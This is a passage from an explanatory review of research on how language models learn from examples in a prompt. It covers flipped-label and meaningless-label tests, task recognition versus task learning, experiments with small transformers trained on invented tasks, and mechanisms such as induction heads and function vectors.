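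davinci also had trouble with some of the tasks themselves. On two of them it scored no better than guessing even with correct labels, while the best of the later OpenAI models scored above 80 percent. If *a* is 50 percent in the formula, the result is 50 percent whatever *f* is, so those tasks can't show whether davinci followed the false labels.

Google's PaLM allows a fairer comparison, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data. They showed the same trend with size, though less strongly than the OpenAI models with instruction training. Their accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31 percent. But the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall clearly below guessing at any size. That training apparently made the model's existing associations harder to override, even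 though text-davinci-002, which also had instruction training, overrode them easily.

### Labels without meaning

A model that can learn from examples might still fail to follow flipped labels because it already associates the word "positive" with praise. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove that conflict. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, did 74 points better at learning meaningless labels than at following flipped ones. So the flipped-label test alone can badly underestimate how much a model learns from its examples.

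When Wei and colleagues replaced ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones and gained less from extra examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's two smaller versions scored close to chance, while the largest scored well above it. Instruction training also helped, as the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points.

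Wei and colleagues call the ability to learn arbitrary labels "a form of true symbolic reasoning", but their own experiments suggest something more limited. In one, they swapped words in the reviews for other words from the same prompt, turning the text into nonsense. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. People would fail this too, but the result shows that the models needed the ordinary meaning of the reviews. They had already learned to recognize praise in pretraining, so they had to learn from the prompt only that "foo" stands for it.

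Another test removed language altogether. Each example was a list of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on a hidden formula:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{foo} & \text{if } a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_Nx_N>t\\ \text{bar} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights *a* and the threshold *t* were new in every prompt, so the model couldn't have stored them in pretraining. With lists of 16 numbers, the largest version of Codex scored 19 points above guessing, and the smaller versions at most 9. These results are better evidence of task learning than the film reviews, but worse evidence that size is responsible, because all three versions of PaLM could do the task with lists of up to eight numbers and the largest did no better than the smallest. Neither Codex nor PaLM did better than a standard statistical program that learned from the same examples.

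### Task location and task learning by size

Pan and colleagues took a model's score with random labels as their measure of task location, because such labels give the model no rule to learn. To measure task learning separately, they replaced each label with a meaningless number, letter or symbol and removed any wording that described the task. They also reassigned the symbols to labels for every test question, because they had found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

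They tested GPT-3 and two families of open models, Meta's LLaMA and OPT, on 16 datasets with 8, 16 or 32 examples. Task location appeared even in the smallest models. With eight random labels, GPT-3's 350-million-parameter version scored about 10 points above guessing, and larger models and more examples hardly improved on that. Task learning depended on model size. When the labels were meaningless, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while the largest improved steadily and, with 32 examples, did well above their scores with random labels.

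This suggests that Min and colleagues were mostly right about what they studied, which was mainly small models and short prompts. The performance gap between correct and random labels grows as models get larger and prompts get longer.

The flat score with random labels doesn't show that the ability to locate tasks stays the same as models grow. A model that learns more from its examples should also lose more accuracy when their labels are random. Larger models may be better at locating tasks but also more easily misled by random labels, and the two effects could cancel out.

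The two studies also got different results for davinci, the model at the centre of the 2020 dispute. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it did as well with 16 meaningless labels as with correct ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it often lost more accuracy from meaningless labels than any smaller GPT-3 model did. The studies used different datasets, prompts and labels, and davinci could match its ordinary score more easily on tasks where that score was low. Whether it could learn arbitrary labels seems to depend on how researchers tested it.

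Performance rose less steeply with model size on harder tasks. As models grew, they improved quickly at attaching new labels to positive and negative feelings but slowly at attaching them to whether one statement follows from another. One would expect this if the models had to find a familiar idea first and then rename it. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might connect the patterns in its examples to concepts from pretraining, which would make its task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

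### Confidence as well as accuracy

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argue that earlier studies missed much of the effect of labels because they counted only right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95 percent after correct examples and 55 percent after random ones. It is right both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it has become much less sure. Log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, shows the difference:

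$$\ln 0.95\approx-0.05\qquad\qquad \ln 0.55\approx-0.60$$

Kossen and colleagues measured the average log likelihood with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. The table shows how much higher it was with correct labels than with random ones, for models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and the open Falcon family:

| Model | Film reviews | Financial news | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
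| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

A difference of 0.51 means that the typical probability of the correct label was about 1.7 times as high after correct examples. Across nine datasets, random labels almost always made predictions worse wherever a model could do the task, and the largest LLaMA-2 did worse with them on all nine. But on financial news, they affected the smallest LLaMA-2 as strongly as the largest. The labels therefore affected models far smaller than GPT-3, which weakens the idea that only very large models use them.

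Kossen and colleagues tested models on a rule that could not have appeared in pretraining. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and had models identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved with size and with more examples. The models may have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ in general, but they couldn't have learned how these two people wrote. This is some of the clearest evidence that examples can supply a new rule, because the prompt couldn't have just pointed to a task already in the weights.

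Models of various sizes learned to follow flipped labels more often than not, contrary to Wei and colleagues' claim that small models ignore them. But they stayed less certain than with correct labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. Telling a model in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once it had seen enough examples. Models learned either arrangement of the neutral labels "A" and "B" equally well. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining, though they tested only as many examples as those models could take in.

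The order of the examples also mattered. Some prompts gave correct labels first and then an equal number of flipped ones, while others reversed the order. An ideal learner would treat both kinds of prompt alike, since they contain the same mixture, but the models leaned towards whichever rule came last. This may sometimes be sensible, because the latest part of a text is often the best guide to what comes next. But it means that a prompt works differently from a training set, in which the order of the examples shouldn't matter.

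### Competition during pretraining

If task location and task learning are separate abilities, a model could gain one while losing the other. Wang and colleagues tracked both through pretraining, using copies of 11 open models saved at different stages. Like Pan and colleagues, they measured task location with random labels and task learning with symbols. They counted the two abilities as competing whenever one score rose by more than a point between two saved copies and the other fell by more than a point.

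Every model examined for this showed some competition, and some showed it more than half the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because two scores that varied independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time.

Wang and colleagues measured the strength of competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other, so a loss of 1 point alongside a gain of 2 counts as 0.5. At the end of training, models with stronger competition tended to do worse with correct examples (correlation −0.59). But even if that figure includes all 11 models, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation this strong about one time in 18.

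Among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, competition started earlier in the larger ones but was generally weaker. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has enough capacity for both abilities. They also combined the predictions of two saved copies of a model, one that was best at task location and one that was best at task learning. The pair could outperform a single model with more than twice as many parameters in total, which supports the idea that gains in one ability during training had weakened the other.

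### A model that switched between subtracting and counting

A study from September 2026 found much more sudden changes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo3, a recent model whose developers have released its training data and its intermediate versions. One of their tests uses correct examples that happen to form a misleading pattern:

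```
8 - 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 - 189 = 3
```

The full prompt has 32 solved problems, whose answers count upwards from 1 to 32. Then comes a problem such as 68 − 62. A model that does the sum will answer 6, and a model that continues the count will answer 33. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. These are the results for the version with 32 billion parameters:

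| Training text so far | Problems on which the model favoured the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

Each step between these copies added less than 1 percent to the text the model had already trained on. A model choosing at random between the two answers would be right about half the time, so the score of zero at 2.19 trillion tokens means that the model was consistently counting, not that it had forgotten how to subtract. Its scores on ten ordinary tests, including mathematics problems, stayed steady throughout training.

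All the labels in this test are correct, and the model had learned both tasks in pretraining. The change was in which task it located from the same 32 examples. Counting is also a real pattern in the prompt, so a model could fail this test by attending too much to its examples, whereas it fails a flipped-label test by attending to them too little. A single measure of how well a model uses its context can't capture both kinds of mistake.

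Wen and colleagues also ran a flipped-label test, using eight datasets and 24 to 100 examples per prompt. Again, the models switched between following the examples and giving their usual answers. On long film reviews, small models nearly always kept to the usual labels, while large ones often followed the flipped ones. But a saved copy of a model that followed flipped labels on one dataset didn't necessarily do so on another. Across saved copies, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on film reviews had almost no correlation with scores on sorting questions by topic.

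The researchers checked several simpler explanations. The swings also appeared in the model's probabilities, so pass-or-fail scoring hadn't caused them. A single further training step barely changed the model's behaviour, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that simple patterns and more general methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small experiment, they trained one saved copy further on text chosen to favour either counting or subtracting, and its behaviour stabilised in that direction.

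### Model size and computing power

Most of these results support OpenAI's claim that larger models learn better from context, at least within a family of models with similar training. The largest versions of OPT and PaLM learned meaningless labels that their smaller versions couldn't. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's original chart, where few-shot scores could have risen entirely because larger models recognized more tasks they had already learned in training.

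But the larger models' advantage may come from their additional training computation rather than their size. When trained on the same amount of text, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 uses about 4.6 times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter version. When Wen and colleagues compared models trained with equal computation, the larger ones no longer had an advantage on these tests. Comparing OpenAI's eight models can't separate the two causes, because the largest used about 1,400 times as much computation as the smallest.

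This distinction does little to weaken the argument made by forecasters in 2020. They relied on companies being able to pay for more training, and computation costs money whether it goes into more parameters or more text. The sudden swings in OLMo3 are a bigger problem for them, because OpenAI tested one finished copy of each GPT-3 model, and a copy saved slightly earlier or later might have used the same examples quite differently.

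## Small models trained from scratch on invented tasks

Nobody can list the tasks in GPT-3's training text, so most tests of whether it learned something from a prompt depend on a guess about what it had already seen. Some researchers avoid this guess by inventing a family of tasks and training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on some of them and nothing else. They then test it on tasks they held back, which it can't have learned in training. Because the tasks are simple, the researchers can often calculate the best possible answer and see how close the model comes.

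### Recognizing a task by Bayes's rule

In the formula for task location, a model's prediction is an average over the tasks it has learned, weighted by how probable each task is given the demonstrations. This is Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that pretraining on connected documents can produce this behaviour, because a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the next words. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" isn't a normal biography, but it resembles one more than it resembles most other text, so "Polish" becomes the most probable continuation.

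Suppose a model initially gives the right task a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and each demonstration is five times as probable under that task as under the others. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by five:

$$\text{odds after }n\text{ demonstrations}=\frac{5^n}{99}$$

| Demonstrations | Probability of the right task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
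| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 97% |

The model could do the task equally well all along, but a user would see a rapid improvement that looks like learning. After five demonstrations there is little doubt about which task is meant, so further ones hardly help. Under the formula, a task the model doesn't know starts with a probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it.

Xie and colleagues tested this account with invented languages. They made five "concepts", each a random process that moves between hidden states with its own probabilities and produces a token at each step. They generated 1,000 documents from these concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small models on them. The test prompts contained up to 64 short examples from a single concept. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length. Length helps because the text of an example is evidence about the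 concept even before its answer appears.

A four-layer transformer failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the formula predicts. Extra examples also made no difference to a model trained on only one concept, which had never needed to work out which concept a document came from.

The researchers then compared models of different sizes on the known concepts. These results are for a 50-token vocabulary and 64 examples. Loss is measured on new documents like those in the training set, and lower is better. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

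| Model | Parameters | Loss | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

All these prompts came from concepts in the training data, so better recognition of those concepts is enough to explain why accuracy rose with size. The same may be true of GPT-3. Xie and colleagues also note that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one, though both had the same loss, which suggests that larger models use examples better in some way that the loss doesn't measure. This evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap and the advantage disappeared with a 150-token vocabulary.

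The small models shared some of GPT-3's odd behaviour. Rearranging the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In another version of the data, the models predicted less accurately with a few examples than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's layout interfered, since a document would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that recognition still succeeds, given enough examples, if the evidence in each example outweighs the confusion from these jumps.

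### A proof about identifying tasks

That proof covers only one kind of invented language, and it assumes unlimited examples and a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a more general result in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, for a limited number of examples and an imperfect model. As examples are added, the probability of the prompt under any wrong task shrinks exponentially relative to its probability under the right one. With enough examples, the model's answers are almost as accurate as those of the best possible predictor. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

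The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, and the test task is one of them.
- The model has learned the probabilities in that text to within a small error.
- Every task has at least some minimum share of the text, and every token has at least some minimum probability wherever it might appear.
- Within a task, the text before a line break tells the model little about the text after it.
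- The tasks differ enough from one another, and the right label is clearly more probable than the wrong ones.

The first assumption already contains much of the conclusion, because a model tested only on tasks from pretraining has nothing new to learn. Wies and colleagues leave open the question of tasks outside the mixture. The proof shows that a modest number of demonstrations can be enough, even though a list of solved examples looks unlike ordinary text. The proof also holds when the labels in the prompt are random, which agrees with the small effect of random labels in some tests of language models.

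The result holds with random labels because the last assumption requires tasks to differ in their input texts. If *c* is the minimum probability of a token, the choice between two rules for a one-token label can change the logarithm of an example's probability by at most ln(1/*c*). The proof needs tasks to differ by more than that on average, so a difference in labels isn't enough. For example, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether the same reviews mention a person wouldn't qualify, because only the labels differ. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases where a model would most need to learn from the labels.

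### Fitting a rule with 20 unknown numbers

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied a task for which a list of known answers is little use. Each prompt has a hidden rule that multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 coefficients and adds the results:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}$$

Each prompt gives the model several inputs with their correct *y*, and the model must predict *y* for another input. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million such prompts, each with new random coefficients, and did not train it on any text.

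Each example gives one equation about the coefficients. With two coefficients, the input (2, 1) and the answer 7 give 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 7, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. A second input, (1, 3), with the answer 11 gives *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 11, and only *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3 satisfy both. Finding 20 coefficients takes 20 equations, none of which follows from the others. With only ten examples, even the best possible predictor has half the average squared error of a program that always answers zero. If the answers contained random noise, 20 examples would give only an estimate of the coefficients, and more examples would improve it.

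Least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, finds the exact coefficients from 20 or more noise-free examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. The transformer did almost as well as least squares with every number of examples the researchers tried.

Memorization can't explain the model's low error. Even if the model had stored all 32 million sets of coefficients from training and always picked the best one, its error would have been about 0.2. In another run, Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 sets, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5, yet the model did nearly as well as before. It had learned a procedure for working out coefficients, which is meta-learning in the older sense.

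The procedure was less general than least squares, which has no error in any of these noise-free tests:

| Change to the test prompts | Transformer's error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| The signs of the new input don't match those of the examples | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The test with mismatched signs shows that the model wasn't just averaging the answers to similar examples, because there were none. But a person who knew how to solve the equations could also solve them with larger numbers.

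Training can also supply information that the examples in the prompt don't. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on decision trees, rules that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples, its error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning such trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 with inputs simplified to help it. The transformer had an advantage because all its training trees were the same shape as the test trees, so it only had to learn the other details of each new tree from the prompt.

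The Bayesian account also explains these results if its list of tasks includes every possible set of coefficients, but choosing from that list amounts to learning a rule.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

Xie's model failed on new tasks while Garg's succeeded. One possible reason is that Xie's was trained on five concepts and Garg's on millions of rules. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training rules directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of rules with 8 coefficients, using prompts with up to 16 examples and some random noise in the answers.

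They compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. One knows only the rules in the training set and averages their coefficients, giving rule *i* a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{E_i}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *E*ᵢ is the sum of the rule's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in this case. If one rule's squared errors add up to 1 more than another's, its weight is about seven times smaller. This is the best possible predictor for known rules, but it does badly on new ones because it can only blend the rules on its list. The other predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients slightly closer to zero to allow for noise. It is the best predictor for new rules.

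With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer closely matched the predictor that knows only those rules. With more rules, it began to do much better than that predictor on new rules. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression, even on rules halfway between two it had trained on.

More training on the same rules moved the transformer towards choosing among them when there were fewer than about 16,384, but towards ridge regression when there were more than 32,768. Ridge regression also works for rules absent from training, even though training adjusts a model only to reduce its error on the training rules, and a predictor that memorized those rules would have the lowest error.

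The transformer needed to train on surprisingly few rules. The number required roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, reaching about 65,000 for 32 coefficients. The number of possible rules grows far faster. Even if each coefficient could take only two values, there would be 256 rules with 8 coefficients and more than 4 billion with 32. The transformer therefore couldn't have relied on having trained on a rule close to every new one.

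Larger models needed more rules before they generalized. A smaller transformer began to generalize at between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, far fewer than the main model needed. Making the small model deeper or wider raised that number, presumably because it could then memorize more rules.

### Fit against complexity

Raventós and colleagues didn't fully explain why a model would give up the method with the lowest training error. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complicated it is.

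In one task, a model is shown balls drawn from one of several urns, with each ball put back afterwards, and must predict the next ball's colour. A memorizing model infers which training urn the balls probably came from and uses the proportions in that urn. A generalizing model estimates the proportions from the balls it has been shown, without using what it learned about specific urns. If there are two colours, every mixture was equally likely at the start and six of the first eight balls are red, the generalizing model should give red a probability of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70 percent.

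Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained model as a blend of the two methods, with weights that depend on

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorizing fits the training tasks, and Δ*C* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constant γ sets how much the fit counts, and α makes each training step count for less than the one before.

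The penalty grows with the number of tasks because a memorizing model has to store them all. At four bytes per number, 64 rules with 8 coefficients each take up 2 kilobytes, and 32,768 rules take up a megabyte. The instructions for ridge regression stay the same length. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity similarly, by compressing the code and data for each method and measuring the compressed size.

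Early in training, *N* is small and the simpler, generalizing method has the advantage. If there are few tasks, the better fit of memorizing soon outweighs the small penalty, and the model can lose its earlier ability to handle new tasks. If there are many, the model takes much longer to switch to memorizing. The two methods also give more similar answers as the number of tasks grows, which reduces the difference in fit, so in some cases the model might never switch.

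After fitting only three constants in their formula to a set of training runs, the researchers could predict the outputs of other transformers very closely, including ones trained on different numbers of tasks. In regression, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation on average. They dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only makes a model generalize more, because in the urn task even models trained on many urns drifted slowly towards memorizing. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose tasks in which two methods explain nearly all of a model's behaviour, and they fitted the formula to prompts from known tasks, not new ones.

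This resembles Gwern's argument in 2020 that one general procedure for learning tasks takes less space than many separate ones. These experiments show that small transformers can learn a general procedure. But Gwern expected this to happen in larger models, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening a model made it memorize more, as if it had a weaker preference for simple solutions. A larger model would generalize better only if its training data also contained enough different tasks or if it had some other advantage. Garg and colleagues found such an advantage when every training prompt had a new rule. Their larger models fitted rules more accurately and usually performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

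The researchers also disagree about whether to call this behaviour Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called the generalizing models "non-Bayesian" because they didn't make the best use of the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same predictions are the best possible for someone who expects any rule from the wider family. A separate objection applies to language models. If the order of a prompt's examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor should, on average, keep the same predictions after it generates further examples from them and adds those examples to the prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert knowledge, cites evidence from the same year that language models violate this condition.

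### Invented languages and rare tasks

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a task somewhat closer to writing text than fitting coefficients is. Each randomly generated language is defined by a simple machine that moves between states, and each state allows only certain symbols to come next. Each prompt contains several strings from one language, and the model must continue with strings that follow the same rules. None of the test languages appeared in training.

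Transformers learned these new languages from the prompt much better than LSTMs and other recurrent networks did. The opposite happened on Xie's five concepts, where an LSTM beat every transformer on all three vocabularies, though by a smaller margin on one. The experiments differ in other ways, but the reversal suggests that being good at recognizing known languages doesn't make a network good at learning new ones.

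The transformers' predictions were close to those of a program that counts which symbols followed the last few in the prompt. If "ca" came before "b" three times and before "d" once, the program would favour "b" after the next "ca". This is a simple form of learning, but it takes the rules of the language from the prompt. It is also useful for natural language. When the researchers built this counting into models with 340 million parameters and trained them on ordinary text, perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell by up to 6.7 percent.

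Besides the number of tasks, their frequency matters, because some are much more common than others. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) examined training data with "heavy tails", meaning that unusual tasks turn up fairly often. A coefficient above 6 or below −6 appears about twice in a billion draws under a standard bell curve, but about once in a hundred under Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve.

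Azizian and Hasan proved that heavier tails help a model identify the right task from its prompt, especially when the test tasks differ from those in training. A model that gives almost no probability to large coefficients needs a lot of evidence before it predicts one. But heavier tails also make it harder to generalize from a limited training set, because the set contains only a few of the many possible unusual tasks. Their experiments with randomly changing quantities, including some that depend on their own past, fit this trade-off.

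*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a relationship between a model's performance, the length of its prompt and the difference between the pretraining data and the test task. In the paper's simplest case, a well-chosen prompt could move a one-layer transformer's predictions towards a task that differed from its pretraining.

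### From invented tasks to ordinary text

These experiments show that a standard transformer with fixed weights can work out a rule that wasn't in its training data. GPT-3's design alone therefore doesn't imply that it was choosing among known tasks. Wei's tests on lists of numbers also suggest that some models trained on text can do something similar to Garg's model, since PaLM and Codex learned rules with new coefficients from their prompts.

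It is less clear that ordinary pretraining would teach a model to do this well. The experiments that showed learning, by Garg, Raventós and Akyürek, all trained models on sequences of examples of a single task, the same form as the test prompts. Wies and colleagues object that such experiments don't explain how a model can learn from prompts unlike its training text. Xie's training documents weren't lists of solved examples, but the model failed when tested on new concepts, so that experiment showed recognition rather than learning. OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that some web pages repeat a small task many times, but Raventós and colleagues note that large text collections contain very few examples in the right format for in-context learning.

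The thresholds don't carry over to language models either. A threshold of 16,000 to 33,000 rules applies to one model, one level of noise and rules with 8 coefficients. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, or whether translating from French and translating from Romanian are two tasks or one. Raventós and colleagues suggest only that their result may mean language models can learn many tasks quite unlike their training text. Azizian and Hasan cite several 2025 studies in which models had limited ability to handle numerical tasks outside their training range.

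The effect of variety is more likely to carry over to language models, because it appeared in several kinds of task. Below the threshold, training on more data without adding new tasks made models worse at learning from a prompt. If language models behave the same way, the forecasters who expected scale alone to produce general ability were also relying on the variety of the web. A company that trained a larger model on more text of the same kinds might get one that is better at its existing tasks but no better at learning new ones.

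## What happens inside a model as it reads examples

The experiments on invented tasks show what a transformer can learn to do with a prompt when trained to do so. Other researchers have looked inside language models trained on ordinary text to see how they use examples. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3's weights, so most of this work uses smaller or newer models.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. Part of each layer processes every token's list separately. The other part, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of units called attention heads. For the current token, a head computes a weight α for each token so far and adds up information *v* from all of them:

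$$\text{output}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

An attention head weights each token by how well it matches the current one, using a standard the head learned in pretraining. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads. Examples in the prompt can affect a model's answer only through attention heads, so most research on how in-context learning works focuses on them.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the pair makes "B" more probable as the next token. One of their illustrations is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which "Mrs Dursley" appears several times. Treating each name as a single token, the process works like this:

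1. At every token, a head in an early layer adds information about the token just before it. The numbers for "Dursley" now include the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. When the model reaches "Mrs" again, a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to tokens that had "Mrs" before them.
3. That head, called the induction head, copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of "Dursley".

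The same process produces mistakes. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less well than it did before those heads formed, because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

Olsson and colleagues, who included Tom Brown and Ben Mann of the GPT-3 paper, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units). It rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same short period in which induction heads formed, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

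Single-layer models had neither induction heads nor the sudden improvement, which is consistent with the process needing heads in two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one head could do both steps, single-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that induction heads formed during a sudden improvement in small transformers. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, and they warned that some other change at the same point in training might be responsible.

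An induction head predicts the next token by copying one from earlier in the prompt, so it can repeat a made-up name such as "Gigamuru" that wasn't in the pretraining data. This is a simple kind of learning from the prompt that doesn't require the model to locate a stored task. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads also work with approximate matches. After a film review labelled "foo", such a head could give the same label to a similar review, which would help explain how models learn meaningless labels. But copying can't produce the answer to a new sum or the translation of a new sentence, because neither is in the prompt.

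It also doesn't explain why GPT-3 gained more from examples than smaller models did. The 0.4-nat improvement was about the same in models of many sizes, while the benefit of examples in OpenAI's tests grew with model size.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that fits task location much better. They looked for the part of a model's internal state that represents the task, using more than 40 simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or the French for an English word. For each task, they followed these steps:

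1. They gave the model many prompts with correct examples of the task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They gave it prompts in which the answers were shuffled among the examples, so the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They took the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, and added their averages for one task together.

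The result is a list of numbers called a function vector. Todd and colleagues added it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the layers, while the model was processing a new word. These are the average percentages of correct answers on six tasks, with and without the vector:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
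|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J never wrote a word's opposite within five tokens when it continued "When I think of [word], I usually". With the vector for opposites, it did so 61 percent of the time. It wrote the opposite 53 percent of the time with the vector even when the sentence said that the word "can be understood as a synonym for" something.

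Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in programming, which point to a procedure without containing it. The vector for capitals is an average over many prompts, so it's unlikely to hold the name of each new country's capital. The model must supply the name from its weights. Adding the vector in the late layers also had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers have to carry out.

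This is close to a direct observation of task location, but only for tasks the model could already do. The table includes only questions the model answered correctly after ten examples, so it shows how much of an existing ability the vector could bring out. For a new rule, the vector would have to represent the rule itself, and these tests don't show whether it could. Adding two vectors sometimes made a model perform a combination of two tasks, so a model might be able to specify an unfamiliar task by combining familiar ones.

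The exact heads may matter less than the information they carry. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors using a different method of choosing heads, and in one case the two methods had only two of ten heads in common.

In *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhao, Fu and colleagues looked for signs of task recognition in the labels of the examples. They used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in 2020, to convert the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible tokens. In a prompt that paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, "capital" reached the top of the ranking at "Berlin" in layer 17, though the prompt didn't contain that word. When they replaced the two cities with "bar" and "foo", "capital" fell far down the ranking at every layer.

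This comparison isn't conclusive, since "Berlin" might bring up "capital" whatever the task. But Zhao and colleagues also found that when the models recognized a task, one example helped a great deal and further examples added little. When the models didn't recognize a task, they copied the label of a similar example if the prompt had one. The same model can therefore use both task location and copying, and the balance depends on the task.

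### Which heads few-shot prompts depend on

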